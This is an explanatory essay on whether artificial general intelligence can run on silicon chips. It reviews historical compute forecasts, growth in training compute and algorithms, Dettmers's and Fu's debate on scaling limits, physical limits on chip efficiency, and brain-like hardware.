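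Kurzweil went wrong by assuming that growth would keep accelerating. He argued that faster computers help engineers design the next ones, and that spending on computing grows as well, so the doubling time itself should shrink. Fitting a curve to twentieth-century machines gave him this formula for the calculations per second that $1,000 buys:

S = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

It gives about 10¹⁶ for 2023 and about 5 × 10¹⁶ for 2025, the latter more than a thousand times what $1,000 of Colossus provided. Kurzweil believed that performance per dollar was doubling every year by 2005 and would soon double faster. Epoch AI's current figure is a doubling every 1.7 years.

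Moravec and Bostrom both expected memory to keep pace with speed, at about one byte for each operation per second. Moravec's estimate for a computer matching the human brain therefore included 100 terabytes of memory. A leading GPU has thousands of times less memory than this ratio implies for its speed.

Moravec also thought nobody would use a $20 million supercomputer to imitate one person when people were so plentiful, so AI researchers would have to wait until the hardware cost about $1,000. Instead, companies spent billions of dollars on single machines, partly because one trained model can serve millions of users. He did foresee that large computers would do the training and cheaper ones would run copies of the result.

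None of these forecasts depended on quantum computers. Moravec thought they would matter eventually, but wrote that "humanlike robots are likely to arrive without their help". Bostrom's paper mentions quantum computing only in a note, as something that "maybe" deserves consideration in the longer term, though the paper is sometimes cited as linking superintelligence to quantum technology. He assumed that quantum effects play no role in how the brain thinks.

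### What the forecasters expected machines to do

IBM's Blue Gene/L passed Bostrom's lower target in 2005, reaching 2.6 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, but no AI of human ability followed. He had treated software as a separate problem, and made what he called a wild guess that by 2012 neuroscientists would understand the brain's learning rules well enough to copy them. He dismissed backpropagation, the standard method for calculating how to adjust a network's weights, because it "doesn't scale well" beyond a few thousand neurons. Nearly all of today's leading systems use backpropagation to train networks with billions of weights. In a 2008 postscript, he gave superintelligence less than a 50% chance of arriving by 2033.

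His mistake about backpropagation supports Moravec's view that AI becomes more capable as hardware improves. Researchers already had the method in the 1980s, but computers weren't fast enough to show what it could do.

Moravec compared human abilities to a landscape that computers were slowly flooding. Arithmetic lay in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and social interaction and hand-eye coordination on the peaks. He expected the water to cover the peaks by about 2048, so it is too early to judge that forecast.

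Kurzweil has repeatedly predicted that AI will match every human ability by 2029, as *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) recounts. He expected programmers to achieve this mainly by scanning brains and copying their design, but current systems weren't built that way. His date now looks more plausible than his hardware forecast. Computing is hundreds of times more expensive than he expected, but companies have made up for that by buying far more of it.

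Kurzweil's broader record is poor. The researcher Stuart Armstrong had volunteers check the predictions Kurzweil made in 1999, many of which had little to do with AI. In *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong concluded that fewer than half of the predictions for 2009 had come true, while Kurzweil counted 102 out of 108 as correct. The predictions for 2019 did worse, with assessors judging more than half of them strongly wrong in *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (2020).

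### Separating Moore's law from spending

Moore's law accounts for only part of the growth in AI's computing power. Gordon Moore observed in 1965 that the number of transistors on the most economical chip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he revised the rate to every two years. The number per chip has kept rising at about that pace. But a 2023 article in the magazine Asterisk reports that the cost of a transistor stopped falling in 2011 and that clock speeds, the number of cycles a chip completes per second, have been flat since 2004. AI chips have continued to improve because they do more calculations in parallel, at lower numerical precision, with circuits designed for multiplying matrices.

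| What grows | Growth per year | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 1.4× | Asterisk |
| AI chip performance per dollar, since 2023 | 1.5× | Epoch AI |
| Speed per chip in leading AI supercomputers, 2019–2025 | 1.6× | Pilz and colleagues |
| Number of chips in those supercomputers | 1.6× | Pilz and colleagues |
| Hardware cost of those supercomputers | 1.9× | Pilz and colleagues |
| Total speed of those supercomputers | 2.5× | Pilz and colleagues |
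| Cost of training a leading model | 3.5× | Epoch AI |
| Training compute of leading language models, since 2020 | 5× | Epoch AI |

Most of the growth in training compute came from spending. Training compute that grows fivefold a year increases by a factor of about 3,000 in five years. Spending that grows 3.5 times a year accounts for a factor of about 500. Cheaper computation accounts for the remaining factor of six, which is all the growth AI developers would have had with fixed budgets.

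Developers spent the extra money on using more chips and running them for longer. In a separate analysis of the period since 2018, Epoch AI found that the number of chips in a training run grew by a factor of 1.69 a year, the length of the run by 1.53 and the speed of each chip by 1.41. Faster chips account for only about a quarter of the growth in training computation, measured in orders of magnitude.

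This makes forecasting AI from chips alone risky, even for pessimists. Asterisk considered a scenario in which slow memory would limit growth in training compute to at most threefold between 2023 and 2030. Epoch AI reports that training compute grows more than threefold each year.

### How much better algorithms contributed

A better algorithm has the same effect as more hardware, because it gets better performance from the same amount of computation. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that reaching a given level of performance with a language model took 22,000 times less training compute in 2023 than in 2012. That is an improvement of about 2.5 times a year, which is faster than chips improved.

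In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find out which inventions produced this gain. They built a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, then removed or replaced one improvement at a time and measured how much more computation the network needed to reach the same accuracy. Most improvements saved less than half the computation. Even with estimates from other research for the improvements they couldn't test, all of them together explained a gain of less than 100 times on small networks.

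One proposed explanation is that some inventions save more computation as training runs get larger. In one study, an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one word at a time, needed 7.9 times as much computation as a transformer to reach a modest accuracy and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Extrapolating to the scale of training runs in 2017 gives a factor of 77. By the study's estimate, switching to transformers and finding a better balance between model size and training data accounted for most of the gain in efficiency by 2023. The largest networks tested had fewer than 30 million weights, so the estimates for large models are long extrapolations.

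If they are right, someone limited to the computers of 2012 would have gained little from a decade of new algorithms. More computing power may also help researchers find those algorithms, since they need it to test their ideas. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) builds this into a model of AI progress, in which halving the growth rate of computing power halves the growth rate of ability. The model excludes the possibility that AI systems could accelerate AI research through better software alone.

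Estimates of how quickly recent models are becoming more efficient are very uncertain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses two families of Meta's LLaMA models to estimate how quickly the compute needed for a given level of ability is falling. The estimates are factors of 5 and 4 a year, with confidence intervals of 2 to 10 and 1 to 10, where a factor of 1 would mean no progress.

### Biological anchors

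The classic forecasts give dates for running a program that matches the brain, not for training one. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, Carlsmith's colleague at Open Philanthropy, used training compute to forecast when somebody could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. This differs slightly from AGI because it is defined by effects rather than abilities.

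Her forecast used totals from biology as reference points, or anchors. The lifetime anchor is the computation a brain does while a person grows up, about 10²⁴ FLOP. The evolution anchor is the computation done by all the nervous systems that existed before humans appeared, about 10⁴¹ FLOP. If this took a billion years, all the nervous systems alive at any one time together did an average of about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP/s.

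Other anchors fell between these two. They were estimates of how much training a neural network would need if it did about as much computation per second as a brain. The amount depends heavily on how long the network has to act before it gets feedback on how well it did. A network that predicts the next word gets feedback immediately, while one that learns to run a business might wait a year each time, which is about 30 million times as long as a second.

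Cotra weighted the anchors, combined them with forecasts of hardware prices, algorithmic progress and the most anyone would spend on a single training run, and got a median date of around 2050.

Eliezer Yudkowsky made the main criticism in 2021, and the blogger Scott Alexander discussed it at length in 2022. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) summarizes the criticism as the view that the biological totals may have little to do with the computation intelligence requires, and that a better algorithm could make them irrelevant.

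Experience since then suggests that the lifetime anchor is too low for current methods. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, clearly wasn't AGI. Asterisk cites outside estimates that it had 400 billion to a trillion weights and was trained on about 8 trillion tokens. At 6 FLOP per weight per token, training it took 2 × 10²⁵ to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, at least 20 times the lifetime total.

Reaching the evolution anchor of 10⁴¹ FLOP would take about 22 years of fivefold annual growth in training compute, starting from GPT-4. If training costs also kept growing at their current rate, the final run would cost about a trillion times as much as GPT-4. With a fixed budget and chips improving at their current rate, it would take about 90 years. If AGI required this much computation, it would be fair to call it unaffordable on silicon. But engineers can change a design deliberately, so it isn't obvious why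 they would have to repeat evolution's search.

Cotra moved her median forecast to about 2040 in a 2022 update. She had become more optimistic that training with quick feedback would be enough, and she based more of her forecast on AI that automates research. Epoch AI's researchers have since tried to make estimates without biological comparisons. Their "Direct Approach" estimates an upper limit on the training compute needed from how language models' errors shrink as the models grow.

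### What systems on ordinary chips can do in 2026

All of the systems below run on GPUs or similar silicon chips. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines the results of many tests into one score. Epoch AI gives GPT-4 a score of 125.8 in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and OpenAI's newest model 167 in *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026). In September 2024, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since then. Models without this ability had improved by 6 points a year. The index is useful for comparing models, but a 14-point gain doesn't correspond to any particular new skill.

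The research organization METR measures the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, counting length as the time a skilled person needs. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced this measure, which METR calls a time horizon. GPT-4's time horizon was about three and a half minutes. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR reports at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, but warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Most of the tasks involve software, and a 50% success rate would be too low for most jobs.

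AI has improved fastest in mathematics. When FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems, launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of them. QbitAI (September 2026), in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version with 43 problems. Epoch AI (June 2026), in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. The test does not measure the ability to find questions worth answering, which mathematicians also need.

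The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disputed that Astra is artificial general intelligence (AGI), according to Expansión's *AGI has arrived* (September 2026). The computer scientist Yann LeCun calls language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence in Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (September 2026).

Some evidence supports them. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, September 2026) reports that people had to intervene in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Two papers are a very small sample, but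 the failures suggest that models are much better at tasks with a clear measure of success than at judging what is worth doing.

These objections concern how current systems learn and reason, and different software might address them. LeCun's alternative, a system that learns how the physical world behaves, also runs on ordinary chips.

### What this record implies about silicon

The fastest computers passed Moravec's estimate of the brain's processing power more than twenty years ago, so speed alone evidently doesn't produce AGI. But people who conclude that AGI can't run on silicon have to explain why abilities kept improving as developers trained larger models with better methods. If intelligence depended on something classical computers lack, progress should stop at the tasks that need it. Chess, fluent writing and research-level mathematics all once looked like such tasks. Progress could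 still stop at a task nobody has identified, and only AGI on a classical computer would settle the question.

A lack of raw speed also probably doesn't explain the shortcomings of current systems. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known AI data centre has the capacity of 1.5 million NVIDIA H100 chips, or about 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. Carlsmith thought there was less than a 10% chance that matching one brain takes more than 10²¹ FLOP/s. At full speed, the data centre could do the 10²⁴ FLOP of the lifetime anchor in about 11 minutes. Both the data centre and a quantum computer would still need the right program and training data.

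The claim that AGI will be too expensive on silicon is harder to dismiss, because much of the recent progress depended on bigger budgets. Five more years of growth at the same rate would increase spending on each training run another 500-fold, which even the richest companies couldn't afford. If AGI needs thousands of times more computation than today's models, its arrival will therefore depend on how much further chips and algorithms can improve.

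## Whether silicon chips are close to their physical limits

The computer scientist Tim Dettmers thinks chips have almost no improvement left to offer. He makes this case in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (December 2025). He knows the subject well, having made his name with methods for running neural networks on less precise numbers. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Computation is physical. A processor has to bring distant pieces of data together before it can combine them, and moving data costs more than arithmetic.
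2. Linear progress needs exponential resources. In AI, as in particle physics, each new step of the same size costs several times as much as the one before.
3. The performance that a dollar buys on a GPU peaked around 2018. Since then, gains have come from features that engineers can add only once, such as lower numerical precision.
4. Better GPUs used to pay for the exponential growth in computation. Now AI developers have to pay for it themselves, so there are "maybe one, maybe two more years of scaling left".
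5. The transformer is close to physically optimal, and engineers will run out of ways to improve whole racks of chips in 2026 or 2027. Even a superintelligence couldn't improve any of this much.

Dettmers also defines AGI more broadly than most people in this dispute. He thinks the term should cover physical work, which he calls the largest part of the economy. He expects robots to fall short because data from the physical world cost too much to collect, and because many of the remaining jobs, such as folding laundry, aren't worth automating. Neither reason concerns transistors, and even if he is right about robots, a silicon system might still do every intellectual task that people can do.

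### The end of Dennard scaling

Until the mid-2000s, shrinking a transistor improved nearly everything about it. Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM explained why in 1974. The power a transistor uses for switching is roughly

P = C × V² × f

Here C is the transistor's capacitance, which determines how much charge it takes to raise the voltage, V is the voltage, and f is the number of times the transistor switches per second. Suppose engineers shrink every dimension of the transistor to 0.7 of its former size and lower the voltage to match. Capacitance also falls to 0.7, and the transistor can switch 1.4 times as fast. Its power falls to 0.7 × 0.7² × 1.4, or about half. A chip of the same size can now hold twice as many transistors and run 40% faster without giving off more heat.

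Dennard scaling ended because engineers couldn't keep lowering the voltage. A transistor leaks a little current even when it is off. Running it at a lower voltage requires a lower threshold for turning it on, and in an ideal transistor at room temperature, lowering the threshold by 60 millivolts raises the leakage tenfold. Chips now run at about 0.7 volts. If the voltage stays the same while everything else scales as Dennard described, the heat from each square centimetre doubles with every generation. Manufacturers therefore stopped raising clock speeds, which Asterisk dates to 2004.

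Engineers later solved much of the leakage problem. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) recall in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* that an industry roadmap from the early 2000s expected leakage to account for most of a processor's power by the end of that decade. If a chip with 80 billion transistors, like NVIDIA's H100 GPU, were built with older transistors, leakage would waste 520 watts. Manufacturers instead adopted transistors shaped like fins, whose gates surround the channel on three sides. Measurements on such transistors imply a leakage of about a hundredth of a watt for the same chip. Leakage was a real physical problem, but the roadmap underestimated how much a change of design could reduce it.

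### Moving a number costs more than multiplying it

Dettmers's first premise is correct. Ho and colleagues collected rough figures for the energy that different operations take on modern chips. A femtojoule is 10⁻¹⁵ joules.

| Operation | Energy in femtojoules |
|---|---|
| One 16-bit FLOP | 150 |
| Sending one bit across a chip | 600 |
| Fetching one bit from main memory | 5,000 |
| Sending one bit to another chip | 1,000 to 10,000 |

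At 5,000 femtojoules per bit, fetching a 16-bit number from main memory takes 80,000 femtojoules, more than 500 times the energy of a FLOP. The difference comes mainly from the wires, which a chip has to charge and discharge along their whole length to send a signal. A smaller transistor needs less energy to switch, but a millimetre of wire takes about as much as it did twenty years ago at the same voltage.

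Dettmers writes that the cost of moving data grows with the square of the distance. This is true of the delay along a plain wire, because a longer wire has both more resistance and more capacitance, but designers can make the growth nearly linear by inserting amplifiers. The energy needed grows only in proportion to the wire's length. Still, distance matters even within a chip. The small memory closest to the processing units responds much faster than the larger memories farther away, although they all use the same technology.

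The energy a language model needs for moving data depends on how often the chip can reuse each number it fetches. For the hypothetical model with 100 billion weights, stored at 16 bits each, the chip has to fetch 1.6 × 10¹² bits to produce one token. This takes about 8 joules, while the arithmetic takes 0.03 joules. If the chip produces tokens for 1,000 users at once, it can use every weight 1,000 times per fetch, and fetching the weights takes 0.008 joules per token. Dettmers points out that this gives companies with many users an advantage in running large models. Serving many users at once doesn't remove the problem entirely, because the chip also has to fetch a separate record of each user's conversation.

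Another solution is to shorten the wires by stacking memory and processors. This makes heat harder to remove. An H100 produces 700 watts on 8.14 square centimetres of silicon, or 86 watts per square centimetre, more than ten times as much as a kitchen hotplate produces over the same area. Ten such layers would produce 860 watts per square centimetre, and heat from the middle layers would have to pass through the others to escape. Memory chips also lose their stored charge faster when hot, so they have to refresh it more often. Engineers already stack low-power memory chips, but to stack ten processors without producing more heat than one does now, they would have to cut the power of each tenfold.

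### Why lower precision is a gain that runs out

A chip can also save energy by using shorter numbers. The simplest way to multiply two numbers multiplies every digit of one by every digit of the other, so halving the number of bits in each reduces the circuitry to about a quarter. It also halves the data to move. Developers have gone from 32 bits to 16 and then 8, and some now use 4. According to *DeepSeek V4 and the FP4 Inflection Point*, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V4 model with a mixture of 8-bit and 4-bit numbers, making it one of the first leading models trained this way.

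There is little room to shorten numbers below 4 bits. NVIDIA's *Pushing Intelligence to 4-bit* describes a 4-bit format with only 15 values: zero, and plus or minus 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. To represent numbers outside this range, each group of 16 shares an 8-bit scale factor, which brings the average to about 4.5 bits per number. With a scale factor of 0.01, a weight can be 0.01 or 0.015 but nothing in between. Halving 4 bits twice leaves a single bit, which has only two possible values. Dettmers concludes from his own research that going below 4 bits would save memory only by making computation less efficient.

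### Whether GPUs stopped improving in 2018

Dettmers attributes recent gains to a series of one-off features: 16-bit arithmetic, circuits for multiplying small matrices (Tensor Cores), fast stacked memory, a unit that moves blocks of data in the background, and then 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic. NVIDIA's V100, released in 2017, already had the first three. Comparing it with the H100 at 16 bits therefore shows how much GPUs improved without counting gains from those three features or from lower precision.

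The V100 performs about 1.25 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s on 300 watts and the H100 about 10¹⁵ on 700 watts, so the H100 does more than three times as much arithmetic per joule. The V100 cost roughly $10,000, and Ho and colleagues give the H100's price in August 2023 as $30,000. The amount of 16-bit arithmetic per dollar therefore grew about 2.7 times in six years, or 18% a year. GPUs kept improving after 2018, but at this rate the computation a dollar buys takes more than four years to double, while developers have been increasing training compute fivefold every year.

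Newer chips partly fit Dettmers's description. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis reports that NVIDIA's B300 performs over 50% more operations per second than the B200 at 4-bit precision, the lowest available. It also warns that NVIDIA planned to label racks of its next generation, Rubin, with the number 144 instead of 72, although they would still contain 72 GPU packages. Epoch AI's figure of 49% annual growth in performance per dollar since 2023 suggests faster progress than the comparison above implies. Even if one-off features caused all of the difference, buyers still got the extra computation.

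His forecast about models can't be fully judged until December 2027. He had suggested that Google's Gemini might mark the start of a plateau, but there was no sign of one by September 2026. The best score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index was still rising by about 14 points a year, as it had since late 2024. The index isn't a direct test of his claim about scaling, because better training methods also raise scores.

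### Dan Fu's reply

Dan Fu, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, answered with an essay called *Yes, AGI Can Happen*. He is also a vice president of Together AI, which sells computing for AI and summarized his case in *Research POV* (2025). Fu argues that developers waste most of the capacity they already have. Training runs for models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 often used only about 20% of their chips' maximum speed, and chips that run finished models often reach less than 10%.

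Using all of that capacity would speed up training fivefold at most, and no real program uses all of it. Training compute has been growing fivefold a year, so even perfect software would add only about one year of growth. Training in 4-bit instead of 8-bit arithmetic might double the speed again. Fu's hope for another order of magnitude is therefore reasonable, but developers can make these gains only once, as with the features on Dettmers's list.

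More capacity goes unused when chips run finished models, but some of it isn't waste, because the processing units often have to wait for data from memory, the problem Dettmers describes. Software can still help through speculative decoding, which Fu's company uses. A small model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all at once. When the guesses are right, the large model produces several tokens each time it fetches its weights.

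Fu also argues that models lag behind hardware. Developers need time to build a cluster, then train and release a model, so the models people use today were trained on older chips. When he wrote, clusters with more than 100,000 of the latest GPUs had barely contributed to any released model. The largest known AI data centre, which has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s, could perform about 2.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days at 20% of its maximum speed. That is 50 to 130 times the training compute of GPT-4. Training compute would therefore keep growing for a while even if chips stopped improving now.

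Dettmers's own work shows how much software can achieve. *My Journey Towards Coding Agents* (2026) describes a small open model that solved almost none of the problems in SWE-bench, a test of fixing bugs in real software. It often failed because it couldn't copy function names exactly. Dettmers wrote a program that replaced each wrong name with the closest real one, and this raised the success rate to 7%. Similar changes raised it to 24%, close to the 25% that OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o scored at the time.

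Dettmers and Fu debated their essays in January 2026 on The MAD Podcast episode *The End of GPU Scaling?*. Dettmers again stressed the cost of moving data, and Fu the unused capacity and the lag between chips and models. They disagreed about how far AI can go but agreed that its effects depend on how widely people use it, and both recommended AI agents. Fu said that agents could now help write GPU kernels, the low-level programs that run on the chips, which he had considered an especially hard test. That month, Dettmers wrote that agents should produce more than 90% of code and text. He added that an AI model had produced over 95% of the text of his essay against AGI, mostly from his dictation.

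### How close transistors are to the limit

The physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing information produces heat. Before erasure a bit may be 0 or 1, and afterwards it is always 0. The chip has one fewer bit of disorder, so its surroundings must gain at least as much. At a temperature T of 300 kelvin, or about 27 °C, the least energy this can take is

E = k × T × ln 2 = 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules

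where k is Boltzmann's constant. An H100 uses 700 watts to perform about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, which comes to 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules per FLOP. The same energy could in theory erase about 240 million bits. This makes today's chips look extremely wasteful, but no ordinary transistor chip could get anywhere near Landauer's limit.

One reason is that transistors have to be reliable. Random thermal motion can push a switch into the wrong state with a probability of roughly e^(−E/kT), where E is the energy that holds it in place. If E were only Landauer's minimum, the switch would be wrong half the time. If a tenth of an H100's transistors switch in each clock cycle, the chip performs about 1.5 × 10¹⁹ switches per second. About 60 of these would go wrong every second if E were 40 × kT, compared with one every three months or so if E were 60 × kT. Reliability therefore raises the minimum energy nearly a hundredfold,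 and an ordinary chip turns this energy into heat each time a transistor switches.

Each operation also takes many switches. Ho and colleagues estimate that even a 4-bit multiplication requires at least 30 switches, and that the surrounding control circuits could raise that to 3,000.

Then there are the wires. The energy needed to charge them for one operation is

E = c × L × N × V²

where c is the capacitance per metre, L is the average length of a wire, N is the number of wires and V is the voltage. Ho and colleagues estimated how far engineers could reduce each of these. The table compares today's values with an industry roadmap that extends to 2037, and with the middle of the ranges that Ho and colleagues consider possible.

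| | Today | Industry roadmap | Middle of the possible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage | 0.7 V | 0.6 V | 0.24 V |
| Wire length per transistor | 240 nm | 190 nm | 49 nm |
| Capacitance per metre, relative to today | 1 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Energy per wire, relative to today | 1 | 0.6 | 0.008 |

Engineers could cut the energy per wire more than a hundredfold before reaching physical limits, but the industry's roadmap implies a reduction of only about 40%. This supports a weaker version of Dettmers's claim, that smaller transistors will save little energy over the next decade. Designers could still save energy by using fewer wires per operation.

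Counting the energy used by both transistors and wires, Ho and colleagues estimate that the best possible chip could perform 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule. That is equivalent to about 2.9 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations per joule, 207 times as many as an H100 performs. If each 4-bit operation took 30 switches and each switch used only Landauer's minimum energy, the limit would be about 2,500 times higher.

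The estimate of a 207-fold improvement is uncertain by a factor of about five in either direction, so the remaining improvement could plausibly be between 40-fold and 1,000-fold. Ho and colleagues cite a doubling time of 2.7 years for GPU energy efficiency. At that rate, a 207-fold improvement would take about 21 years, until the mid-2040s.

### Chip factories, memory and electricity

Developers can also get more computation by buying more chips, as long as there are enough chips to buy and enough electricity to run them. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Deep Dive on the 3 Big Bottlenecks to Scaling AI Compute* (2026), Dylan Patel, who heads SemiAnalysis, argues that the tightest limit is shifting from electricity and data centres to chip manufacturing. He expects the main constraint by 2030 to be the supply of machines that print the finest circuit patterns with extreme ultraviolet light, which only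 the Dutch company ASML makes. Memory is already scarce enough that AI's demand for it has raised the prices of phones and personal computers.

Patel thinks the shortage of these machines could limit the world to about 200 gigawatts of AI computing a year. That limit would still allow an enormous expansion, because 200 gigawatts is enough for nearly 300 million H100s at 700 watts each, or almost 200 times the capacity of the largest known AI data centre.

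Electricity supply becomes a problem locally long before it does globally. A data centre with 1.5 million H100s would need about a gigawatt for the chips alone, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, and few places have that much to spare. Worldwide, power stations produce an average of about 3,500 gigawatts. Ho and other researchers argue in *Is Almost Everyone Wrong about America's AI Power Problem?* (2025) that power is less of a bottleneck for American AI than people think.

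Dettmers draws the opposite lesson from biology, arguing that human brains can't get any bigger because a pregnant woman couldn't absorb enough energy to feed both her own brain and her baby's if they were larger, and that computers are close to a similar limit. But engineers can keep adding power in a way that evolution couldn't. A brain runs on 20 watts, while a one-gigawatt data centre has 50 million times as much power.

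For now, the price of chips limits computation more than electricity does. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, running a $30,000 H100 for five years uses about $3,000 of electricity. If chips were free, computation would be only about 11 times cheaper. If they were also 207 times as efficient, it would be about 2,200 times cheaper than in 2023. It couldn't get much cheaper without cheaper electricity, lower precision or a different kind of chip.

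### What a ceiling on efficiency can rule out

A limit on chips rules out AGI only if AGI needs more computation than chips within that limit could supply. Dettmers never estimates that amount in his essay. His principle that linear progress takes exponential resources implies that each step will require more resources than the last, but it doesn't show how many steps are left.

The estimates of the brain's computation can substitute for the missing figure. The next table shows how much power each would require on H100s and on chips at the ceiling that Ho and colleagues calculated, with both running 16-bit arithmetic at full speed. The last column gives the cost of electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

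| FLOP/s needed | Where the figure comes from | Power on H100s | Power at the ceiling | Electricity per hour at the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ | Carlsmith's central estimate | 700 watts | 3.4 watts | 0.03 cents |
| 10¹⁷ | Top of Carlsmith's range | 70 kilowatts | 340 watts | 3 cents |
| 10²¹ | Dettmers in 2015 | 700 megawatts | 3.4 megawatts | $340 |
| 10²⁵ | Emulating the chemistry of brain cells | 7,000 gigawatts | 34 gigawatts | $3.4 million |
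| 10²⁸ | Highest published estimate | 7 million gigawatts | 34,000 gigawatts | $3.4 billion |

If Carlsmith's range is right, developers already have the hardware to run AGI, and more efficient chips would only make it cheaper. If even one AGI system instead needed 34,000 gigawatts, it would use more power than humanity now uses in total, including fuel for cars and heating, and ordinary chips would never be enough.

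Dettmers's case is strongest if his 2015 estimate is right. A single system would then need a million H100s, costing $30 billion. Even with the best possible chips, its electricity alone would cost $340 per hour, more than most employers pay anyone. AGI would be possible on silicon but too expensive for most jobs. But if 4-bit arithmetic were precise enough, the electricity would cost only about $20 per hour.

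The estimated ceiling also limits training. In 100 days, a gigawatt of chips running at full speed could perform about 10²⁸ FLOP today and 2.5 × 10³⁰ at the ceiling. The second figure is at least 50,000 times GPT-4's training compute. Only the evolution anchor, at 10⁴¹ FLOP, is clearly out of reach, because even at the ceiling it would take as much energy as the world now uses in half a million years.

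If AGI needs far more training than today's models get, slower progress in chips would probably delay it, because developers would have to rely on bigger budgets and better algorithms. That is a much weaker conclusion than the title of Dettmers's essay. The ceiling applies only to digital chips that keep memory and processing apart and lose the energy of each switch as heat. Ho and colleagues left out analogue chips, chips that compute inside their memory, and reversible circuits, which recover some of that energy.

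## Brain-like, analogue and living hardware

A human brain runs on about 20 watts, while a single leading GPU uses 700 watts or more. Some people take this as evidence that today's chips compute the wrong way, and that AI will need hardware that works more like a brain. Engineers have built chips that communicate in spikes, chips that calculate with electric currents, light or random noise, and machines that contain living nerve cells.

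### Comparing a brain with a GPU

Power alone doesn't show whether the brain or the GPU is more efficient, because the GPU may be doing more work. FLOP per joule is a better measure, but the brain's figure depends on how much computation the brain does. Dividing Carlsmith's estimates of 10¹³, 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s by 20 watts gives 5 × 10¹¹, 5 × 10¹³ and 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per joule.

NVIDIA advertises a 100-megawatt data centre with 40,000 of its Rubin GPUs. The stated peak speed is 1.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers (1.6 × 10¹² FLOP per joule) and 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s with 4-bit numbers (2 × 10¹³ FLOP per joule).

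| Brain's FLOP/s | Against Rubin at 16 bits | Against Rubin at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | GPU 3 times as efficient | GPU 40 times as efficient |
| 10¹⁵ | Brain 30 times as efficient | Brain 2.5 times as efficient |
| 10¹⁷ | Brain 3,000 times as efficient | Brain 250 times as efficient |

Real programs rarely reach a chip's peak speed. If a chip runs at 20% of its peak, every comparison shifts fivefold in the brain's favour, and the brain comes out slightly ahead in the 16-bit comparison even at 10¹³ FLOP/s.

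If the highest estimate is right, the brain is about 17 times as efficient as the best conventional chip that Ho and colleagues think possible, and engineers could gain a lot by copying it. The brain saves energy by storing the strength of each synapse at the synapse itself and by keeping most neurons silent most of the time. *Brain Efficiency*, an essay on an online forum, estimates that the energy the brain spends on sending signals is within a factor of about ten of the physical minimum for its wiring.

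### Spiking chips

In an ordinary neural network, every unit passes on a number at every step. A unit in a spiking network sends a signal only when it fires, as a neuron does, so a chip can skip the units that aren't firing. Neuromorphic chips also divide their memory among many small processors, which shortens the distance data travel.

In *The SpiNNaker2 chip*, Scholze, Partzsch and colleagues (2026) describe a chip they developed in Dresden and Manchester. It has 152 processors with 128 kilobytes of memory each, and together they can simulate about 150,000 neurons. Every millisecond, each processor looks up which of its neurons should receive the newly arrived spikes and adds the synapse strengths to those neurons' totals. It then sends a spike for every neuron that has crossed its threshold. Each spike travels as a message that contains little more than the sender's number, and routers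 copy the message wherever the paths to its destinations divide.

The largest SpiNNaker2 system, at TU Dresden, has 35,000 chips with 5 million processors. It could hold about 5 billion simple neurons, a twentieth as many as a human brain has, but its developers are still writing the software to use it at that scale. Intel's Loihi 2 has dedicated circuits for neurons and synapses. These circuits make it less flexible but allow each chip to hold about a million neurons. Intel says that Hala Point, a system it announced in 2024, combines 1,152 of these chips and uses at most 2,600 watts.

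Developers have compared these chips with GPUs on a few real tasks. *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2* (Abreu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) adapted a language model with 370 million weights for Intel's Loihi 2 chip. Nearly all of the weights are multiples of −1, 0 or 1, so the chip can add and subtract instead of multiplying. *Neuromorphic Energy-Aware Learning for Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation* (2026) tested a spiking chip called Xylo as a controller for electrodes implanted in the brain to treat Parkinson's disease. It compared Xylo with a Jetson, a small NVIDIA computer for robots and other devices.

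| Task | Hardware compared | Spiking chip's energy use | Spiking chip's speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running a small language model | SpiNNaker2 and A100 GPU | 18 times less | 8 times slower |
| Multiplying two large matrices | SpiNNaker2 and A100 GPU | 4 times more | 700 times slower |
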